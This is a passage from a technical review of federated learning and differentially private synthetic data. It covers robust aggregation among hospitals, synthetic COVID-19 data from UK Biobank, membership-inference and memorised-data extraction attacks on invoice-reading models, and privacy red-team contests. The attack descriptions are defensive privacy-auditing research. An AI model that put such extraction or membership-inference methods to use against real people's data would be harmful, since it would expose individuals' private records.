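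Researchers usually test robust rules by splitting a standard dataset among dozens of simulated clients. ByzFL, an open-source library from 2025, provides common implementations of rules and attacks, which makes such tests easier to compare. Real medical collaborations tend to be much smaller and more uneven. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight aggregation rules, including plain averaging, on data from four hospitals with heart patients, six regions with breast cancer patients and six centres with images of skin lesions. The study used simulated attacks and simple models but kept the real division of patients between institutions. It comes from Sapienza University of Rome and lists no funder.

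Some rules don't work with so few participants. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so it cannot handle one bad hospital out of four. Bulyan, a stricter rule based on Krum, needs 4f + 3, or seven clients for one attacker. Bucketing four hospitals in pairs leaves two buckets, and one bad hospital corrupts one of them.

Weighting a median by the amount of data, as ordinary averaging does, is also unsafe when one centre holds most of the data. One of the six skin centres holds 53.4% of the training images, so a data-weighted median always returns that centre's update and the other five have no effect. If that centre turns malicious, it controls the model completely.

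When a large hospital attacks, the model also loses that hospital's honest data. Malkani separated this loss from the effect of the attack itself by repeating the training without the hospital. The table shows the change in percentage points when the largest hospital in each group attacks. For skin lesions, the measure is accuracy averaged over lesion types.

| Rule | Heart: lost data | Heart: attack | Skin: lost data | Skin: attack |
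|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −8.2 | −7.2 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median, weighted by data | −4.5 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Centred clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted | −3.1 | −11.1 | −15.6 | −16.1 |

The unweighted median and centred clipping stopped most of the attack in both groups. Without the comparison, they would have looked like failures, because most of the drop came from losing the largest hospital's patient data, which no aggregation rule can replace.

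However, robust rules hardly helped the heart group when results were averaged over all attacks and all possible attackers. The unweighted rules ended between 64.1% and 65.0% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for the plain mean. A subtle attack that kept the false update within the normal spread of honest ones lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median, but by only 0.3 points under the mean.

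Defences can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. In *On the Tension Between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, a paper from outside ELSA, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved limits on how fast training with robust rules can converge. These limits show that resisting attacks conflicts with performing well without them. In Malkani's skin data, with every centre honest, the unweighted mean scored 49.6%. Centred clipping nearly matched it at 49.4%, but the median scored 44.3% and Krum 23.2%.

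The unweighted median and similar rules disadvantage some hospitals more than others, because they give less influence to whichever hospital sends the most unusual updates. In the heart group this was the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, but in the skin group it was the largest.

Malkani recommends either filtering updates without regard to centre size and weighting only those that remain, or using unweighted centred clipping. The choice of rule can determine whether joining is worthwhile. Under some rules, staying out of the skin collaboration lowered a centre's accuracy on its own patients by up to 42 points, but under the data-weighted median, the five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving.

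## Sharing synthetic data and testing what leaks

Federated learning needs many rounds of messages and produces a model for only one task. Parties can avoid both restrictions by sharing synthetic data. Each party trains a generative model on its own records under differential privacy and publishes artificial records generated by the model. Others can add these to their own real records and run any analysis they like.

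The guarantee also covers everything people later do with the artificial records, because no calculation on the output of a private algorithm can weaken its guarantee. A party therefore uses its privacy budget only once, when it trains the generative model. But this model has to learn how all the variables relate to one another, so for a single task that everyone has agreed on in advance, federated learning will probably be more accurate at the same ε.

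### A test with COVID-19 data

*Collaborative learning from distributed data with differentially private synthetic data* (Prediger, Jälkö and colleagues, 2024) tests whether small hospitals benefit from sharing synthetic data. They might not, because if a hospital has too few patients to fit a simple statistical model, a generative model trained on the same patients with added noise should be poor as well. The paper's acknowledgements list ELSA's grant.

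The researchers used 58,253 records from UK Biobank, a large health study, all from people with at least one COVID-19 test result by mid-March 2021. These people had joined the study at 16 assessment centres, which they treated as separate parties. In most experiments, the researchers kept only a tenth of each centre's records to make the problem hard, which left a typical centre with records from about 300 people.

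The task was to predict a positive test from five characteristics, including ethnicity and education. The researchers used Poisson regression, which sets the expected number of positive tests to λ = e^(w·x), where x describes the person and w holds the weights to be estimated. Each centre's generative model produced artificial people from a mixture of 16 groups, each with its own frequencies of the five characteristics, then used a Poisson regression to give them test results. Every centre trained its model to protect each person's record with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

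Adding the other centres' synthetic data significantly improved predictions at 13 of the 16 centres. In most cases it brought them close to what pooling all the real data would have achieved. Predictions were scored by the average log-likelihood of real test results from all centres. A model that gives every result a probability of 50% scores −0.69. Barts, one of the centres that improved, had a median score of −3.65 with its own data alone, far worse than guessing.

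The three exceptions, Nottingham, Croydon and Leeds, already had data that predicted well. Leeds gained from one or two synthetic datasets but lost accuracy as more were added, because they outweighed its own good data. At ε = 2 every centre gained. Most of the benefit came from the first five or so datasets. Using only one or two carried a considerable risk that a bad one would make the analysis worse.

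Sharing also helped a large centre with unrepresentative data. Newcastle had 4,737 training records before the researchers reduced the number, but 96.5% of its people were White British, compared with 88.3% overall. Its own model predicted poorly for the whole population, and the shared data improved the predictions. Leaving ethnicity out of the model worked slightly better, but then Newcastle could not have estimated the effect of ethnicity.

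The test favoured the method in one respect, because the generative model contained the same regression that the researchers later ran. The synthetic data might be less useful for questions that the publishers had not foreseen. A centre also can't easily check whether sharing has helped, because the only real data it can test on are its own, which may be unrepresentative.

Prediger and colleagues assumed that all parties were honest, but a malicious one could publish any number of false records. They suggest the other parties could filter these out by comparing datasets, though they did not test this. An honest centre with unusual patients might also look as suspicious as it does in federated learning.

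### Why synthetic data can give false certainty

Suppose 20% of 300 patients test positive. As an estimate for the whole population, this has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. A generative model trained on these patients can produce 30,000 artificial ones. Ordinary software treats them as 30,000 real people and reports a standard error of 0.23 points, although the artificial patients add no new information. The reported error also leaves out the noise added for privacy, which may have shifted the 20%.

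Räisä and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023, and three of the four researchers also worked on the Biobank study. It adapts multiple imputation, in which statisticians fill in missing data several times to see how much the answer varies. It works like this:

1. The publisher's training produces a range of plausible parameters for the generative model, with a probability for each, instead of a single best set. For the method to be noise-aware, this range has to reflect the privacy noise as well as the limited data.
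2. The publisher draws one set of parameters, generates a dataset from it, and repeats this K times.
3. The analyst runs the same analysis on each dataset and gets an estimate w_k with a reported variance v_k.
4. The analyst takes the average of the estimates as the answer and calculates its variance as (1 + 1/K)·b − v̄.

Here b is the variance of the K estimates and v̄ is the average of the reported variances. The estimates differ partly because the true parameters are uncertain and partly because each dataset is a random draw. Only the first matters, so the formula subtracts the second. In the example, with K large and privacy noise ignored, b would be about 2.3² + 0.23² and v̄ about 0.23², so the formula gives the correct standard error of 2.3 points.

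The formula sometimes gives a negative variance. In those cases, Prediger and colleagues added v̄ instead of subtracting it, a conservative choice. They used K = 100, so each centre received 1,500 synthetic datasets from the other 15. Generating many datasets causes no extra privacy loss, because all of a centre's datasets come from one trained model. They judged their results by predictive likelihood and did not measure how often the confidence intervals contained the true values.

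### What an attack can prove

A successful attack shows how large ε must be at least. Suppose it correctly identifies a share TPR (the true-positive rate) of the training records and wrongly accuses a share FPR (the false-positive rate) of the others. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack reliably finds 20% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%, ε must be at least about 3. A developer who claimed ε = 1 has therefore made a mistake in the proof or the code. Looking for such contradictions is called privacy auditing. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might succeed.

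An algorithm can leak seriously even when an attack's overall accuracy is low. If an algorithm publishes one record in a hundred and reveals nothing about the rest, an attacker who guesses at random about the unpublished records is right 50.5% of the time. That is barely better than chance, yet one person in a hundred has lost all privacy. The area under the curve (AUC), which averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, would also be 0.505. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), a paper from outside ELSA, warns against using AUC to judge privacy. A better test is how many training records an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few other records.

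### Attacks on the invoice models

Tito and colleagues attacked their own models to find out which companies' invoices were in the training data. They first tested whether the models had memorised facts about these companies. They blurred the company's name in the image of an invoice, deleted it from the text, and asked the model for the name. The model trained without privacy protection gave the right name for 3.6% of invoices from training companies and 0.2% of the others. It gave the right email address for 13% of 133 invoices from training companies. With differential privacy at ε = 8, at most 0.15% of the names and none of the email addresses were right.

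They also asked the unprotected model for tax numbers on invoices that didn't show one. Its most common answer, which appeared 280 times, was the real tax number of a company in the training data.

The membership attacks used invoices that the models had not seen, from 307 companies in the training data and 353 others. The researchers simulated two attackers:

- The attacker with no knowledge sees only the model's answers and knows the correct ones. A clustering algorithm splits the companies into two groups by how accurate the answers are, and the attacker labels the more accurate group as training companies.
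- The attacker with partial knowledge already knows the status of 15% of the companies. This attacker also sees the model's confidence and error on each answer, and can compare them with those of the publicly available starting model. A classifier trained on the known companies then labels the rest.

The table shows the percentage of companies that each attacker labelled correctly, for all companies and for those with more than ten test questions.

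| Model | No knowledge, all | No knowledge, over 10 | Partial knowledge, all | Partial knowledge, over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, no DP | 56.1 | 65.1 | 59.7 | 65.2 |
| Pooled data, ε = 8 | 55.1 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 58.6 |
| Pooled data, ε = 1 | 55.4 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Federated, no DP | 54.0 | 61.4 | 55.6 | 62.1 |
| Federated, ε = 8 | 53.8 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
| Federated, ε = 1 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |

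Combining each attack with the memorisation test raised the best result to 67%, again on pooled data without DP.

Differential privacy clearly weakened the attacker with partial knowledge. It made almost no difference to the other attacker in the federated case, probably because that attack barely worked even without it. Labelling every company "not in the training data" would be correct about 53.5% of the time.

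The attacks are too weak to test the guarantee itself. With equal numbers of companies inside and outside the training data, even ε = 1 would allow an attacker to be right 73% of the time, which is better than any of these attacks achieved against a model with no protection.

### Attacks on single documents

An attacker may also want to know whether a particular document was in the training data, for instance to prove that a competitor deals with a certain supplier. *DOCMIA* (Nguyen, Kerkouche and colleagues, 2025), also funded by ELSA, presents attacks designed to determine this.

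The first attack requires full access to the model. The attacker trains the model on one question about a document until the answer stops improving, then measures how far the weights moved and how many steps it took. A document from the training data should need less change, because the model has already adapted to it. The attacker repeats this for up to ten questions per document and clusters the documents by the results. Changing a single layer is enough, which makes the attack much faster.

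The second attack requires only the model's answers. The attacker trains a substitute model to reproduce them, then runs the first attack on the substitute.

The researchers tested both attacks on 600 documents, half of them from the training data. Against the invoice model without DP, the attack with full access was right 66.6% of the time, and the one using only answers was right 63.3% of the time. Donut, a model that reads document images without separate text recognition, was more vulnerable, at 75.2% and 74.5%. Rewording the questions, to simulate an attacker who doesn't know the original ones, lowered the full-access attack's accuracy against the invoice model to 64.0%.

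Much simpler attacks did nearly as well. One labelled a document as training data if the model's answers about it were better than average, and it was right 62.3% of the time for the invoice model and 73.3% for Donut. The researchers also gave the new attacks an advantage by choosing settings according to how well the attacks worked, which a real attacker could not check. About 40% of the invoice test documents come from companies absent from the training data, so the attacks may partly have recognised companies instead of documents.

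At a false-positive rate of 3%, the best of the new attacks found 8.7% of the invoice model's training documents. By the formula above, this corresponds to an ε of about 1.1.

Nguyen and colleagues tested differential privacy only on Donut, which they trained on a general collection of business documents at reduced image resolution. Without differential privacy, one version of the attack found 7.3% of the training documents at a false-positive rate of 3%. At ε = 8, it found 2.3%, which is no better than guessing, but the score for the model's answers fell from 0.50 to about 0.2 (the paper gives both 0.19 and 0.22).

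### The Health Privacy Challenge

In ELSA's public contest in 2025, blue teams generated synthetic gene-expression data, which record how active each gene is in a tissue sample, and red teams designed membership inference attacks on the data. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory, CISPA and the University of Helsinki organised the contest, according to ELLIS's *ELSA's Health Privacy Challenge*, and ELSA paid for travel fellowships for the best teams. The final event was in Liverpool in July, at CAMDA, a conference on analysing very large biological datasets.

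One entry, *Privacy Preserving Synthetic Gene Expression Data Generation* (2025), used a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It added differential privacy to hinder attacks. No ranking or overall results from the contest seem to be public, so it is unclear which methods withstood the red teams' attacks.

A second round followed in 2026, with submissions due in May and a conference in Washington in July, according to ELLIS's *ELSA's Health Privacy Challenge at CAMDA 2026*. The results of this round do not seem to be public either. Red teams attacked the synthetic data from 2025. CAMDA lists two datasets for this part, one of 1,089 patients with breast cancer and one of 4,323 patients with ten types of cancer. Both cover 978 genes, with one sample per patient.

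The 2026 round also added a track on single-cell data, with 1.26 million blood cells from 981 donors. As with invoices, protecting individual records would do little for donors' privacy, because each donor contributed about 1,300 cells on average.

ELSA also planned a red-team contest for SaTML 2025, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, but there is no clear evidence that the contest took place. MIDST, a separate contest at the same conference run from outside ELSA, dealt with synthetic tables made by diffusion models. Its organisers at the Vector Institute concluded that such tables leak private information, but they could not tell whether other kinds of generative model leak less.

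### Reporting a guarantee with one number

Attacks usually find far less leakage than ε = 8 would allow, partly because the attacks are imperfect and partly because a single pair of ε and δ can greatly overstate the risk. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting μ instead. Antti Honkela, who led the work on ELSA's privacy plan, is a co-author, and the paper acknowledges ELSA's grant.

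An algorithm that adds Gaussian noise satisfies a series of (ε, δ) privacy guarantees, with a smaller δ for every larger ε. The full series is its privacy profile. If researchers publish only one pair, readers have to allow for the least private algorithm that satisfies it.

Gaussian DP describes the whole list with μ. Imagine that an attacker sees one number and has to decide whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if detecting a person's data is at least as hard as this. Writing Φ(x) for the share of the first curve that lies below x, the limit on any attack is

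TPR ≤ 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ).

For a Gaussian mechanism, ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ correspond to a μ of about 1.67. To keep false positives at 1%, the attacker labels a record as training data only if its number is above 2.33, because 1% of the curve centred on 0 lies above that point. About 25.6% of the curve centred on 1.67 lies above it, so the attacker finds at most about a quarter of the training records.

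The limit is much higher if only the pair is known. The definition also applies with the two datasets swapped, so the attacker must miss at least e⁻⁸ × (0.99 − δ) of the training records, or 0.03%, and could find up to 99.97% of them.

The table shows the same calculation for the three privacy levels in the invoice competition, again with δ = 10⁻⁵ and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| ε | μ | Most an attacker can find, from the pair alone | Most an attacker can find, from μ |
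|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 54.6% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 25.6% |

A single number also makes guarantees easier to compare. Researchers usually choose δ according to the size of the dataset, and values of ε with different δ are not comparable. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵, because its μ is lower (1.26 versus 1.31).

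To find μ for a real training run, Gomez and colleagues use existing software to calculate the exact limit on attacks at every false-positive rate. They then find the smallest μ whose limit is nowhere stricter than the exact one. They also measure the gap between the two limits, which they call regret. If regret is below 0.01, μ overstates the attacker's best possible advantage over guessing by at most two percentage points.

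As a rule of thumb, the fit is this good if the noise is at least twice the clipping norm and training takes at least 400 steps. The invoice competition's runs had far fewer steps, so its organisers would have to check the fit before relying on μ as a full description.

The new calculation gives a μ that is a valid bound for any number of training steps, which answers the objection that Gaussian DP holds only approximately, after very many steps. Earlier researchers did use such approximations, which sometimes made algorithms look more private than they were. Another objection is that μ and regret are two numbers, like ε and δ. However, μ is valid and comparable whatever the regret, whereas ε means little without δ.

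The more serious limitation is that μ doesn't describe some algorithms well. If we know only that an algorithm satisfies a given ε with δ = 0, the corresponding μ is valid but much too pessimistic at low false-positive rates. An algorithm that publishes each person's record with probability δ has no finite μ, because an attacker who sees a published record can be certain it was in the data, with no risk of a false positive. Nobody yet knows the exact profile of some other private methods, including one that picks the option with the highest noisy score.

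In such cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest guarantee available alongside the usual ε and δ. Where possible, this should be the full privacy profile or the equivalent curve of attack limits.
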